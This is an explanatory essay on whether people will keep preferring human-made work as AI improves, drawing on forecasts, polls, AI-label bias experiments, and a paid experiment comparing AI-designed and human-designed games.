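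Some forecasters ask whether people would still be needed, at least in one occupation. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company would make that choice only if coding could continue without the engineers, but they might still add a great deal. If the engineers alone could produce 100 units of work, the AI alone 150, and the two together 400, a company forced to choose would keep the AI and lose more than half its output.

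*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October poll of more than 7,300 American adults, who also expected AI to expand the economy but not employment. In the economists' fast scenario, care and service jobs grow from about 46 percent of the labor force in 2025 to 57 percent in 2050. That forecast depends partly on whether people will still want a person to do those jobs when a machine could.

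### The same work under different labels

Researchers can measure a preference for human work by showing people identical work and changing only who they say made it. In one such experiment, 565 people rated the same paintings lower on liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they were labeled as AI-generated, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026).

*Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art*, a meta-analysis by De Rooij, pools experiments of this kind. Across 26 studies, an AI label had a moderate negative effect on how people understood a work and the meaning they found in it. The effect varied with participants' age, which may mean that attitudes are changing between generations. It also varied so much between studies that De Rooij doubts the bias is a permanent feature of how people see art.

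The same bias affects how people judge writing. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, describes research that found people judged creative writing more harshly when they believed AI had produced it, and that this bias was very hard to reduce. *Know Your Author* (2026) suggests this may be because an AI label makes readers think the story took only seconds to write.

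Whether researchers find a preference for human-made art can depend on how they measure it. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) reports conflicting results from two experiments, one that used rating scales and one that made people choose between two works. The preference appeared when people had to choose.

### What people pay for

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a person. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether people do so with real money. Participants designed simple computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. For comparison, a second AI gave the same agent a single set of instructions and could not play the game or improve it. Other participants then said how much they would pay to play each new game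 for at least a minute instead of the basic game it came from.

Buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. They also rated the AI's games as more creative and more polished. Game developers, graphic designers and other creative professionals had expected to beat the AI by 17 cents. They did better than amateurs but fell 0.16 standard deviations short of the AI.

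Telling buyers whether a person or the AI had designed each game made almost no difference. The AI's games fetched 6.8 cents more than the human-designed ones when buyers weren't told and 6.0 cents more when they were, a change well within the range of chance. Buyers who weren't told also couldn't guess the designer. On average, they put the chance that a person had designed a game at 59 percent for the AI's games and 58 percent for the human-designed ones.

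These results count against the idea that people will keep an advantage in taste after machines take over the routine work, at least for small games. They are weaker evidence about the desire for human work in general. An AI wrote the code for every game, so even the "human" ones were partly machine-made. Few players would also expect to feel close to the designer of a game that lasts a minute. In the experiment Imas describes, people did pay more for a human-made art print when it was the only copy.

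People who want human work also have to be able to recognize it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzed an online test in which 11,123 people tried to tell which of 50 pictures were made by humans. The median participant got 60 percent right. Participants were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if they had picked it as their favorite, and this was equally true of AI and human pictures.

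AI had made 26 of the 50 pictures, or 52 percent. Among the participants most hostile to AI art, 47 percent still chose an AI picture as their favorite. In every group, from the most hostile to the most favorable, between a third and two-fifths chose an AI picture that they believed a person had made. Without reliable labels, much of the extra money people are willing to pay for human work could go to sellers of AI work.

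### Roles that people want to keep human

Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans about AI in late 2025. oracore.dev's *Anthropic’s survey turns AI anxiety into policy* reports that three-quarters judged AI at least as good as people at research, but that even where they thought AI was capable, nearly half wanted none in their own work. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that the most common hope for AI was curing diseases, chosen by 48 percent. The least popular hope was AI as a therapist and a cure for loneliness.

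Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at the Pew Research Center, told the podcast host Wiblin something similar. In Pew's surveys, Americans were willing to let AI help with daily chores but worried that it would erode human abilities.

Americans therefore seem most eager for AI to help with medical research, where progress would matter most to them, and least eager for it to replace personal relationships. The same person can insist on a human therapist and still be delighted if AI cures cancer.

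Whether a preference for people slows progress depends on who has to wait for them. If patients want a human doctor to explain a treatment, a shortage of doctors would limit appointments but would not delay the next drug. An artist's admirers may wait years for a new painting without holding up anyone else. A human judge can delay a factory whose owners are in a land dispute, and a human leader can delay a whole industry by taking a year to decide whether to allow it. Keeping judges and leaders human could therefore make human thought a limit on progress.

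### Price and habit

People often state preferences without having to pay for them. Someone willing to pay 20 percent more for a human lawyer would choose one who charged $120 over a machine that charged $100, but would switch to the machine if its price fell to $5, even if they felt the same about lawyers. Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers had to back their preferences with their own money, which may be one reason their answers differ so much from those in *Struggle Premium*.

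The preference could also weaken as people get used to AI art. PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep* quotes a comparison with photography, which caused similar anxiety in the nineteenth century and is now an established art form. The experiments in De Rooij's meta-analysis date from 2017 to 2024, when AI art was new to most people. Children who grow up with it may not see an AI label as a reason to like a picture less.

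Preferences for a particular person's work should last longer. In Bostrom's example, a bride wants her sister to give a speech. Cheaper machines wouldn't weaken such preferences, and might leave people with more money and time for one another.
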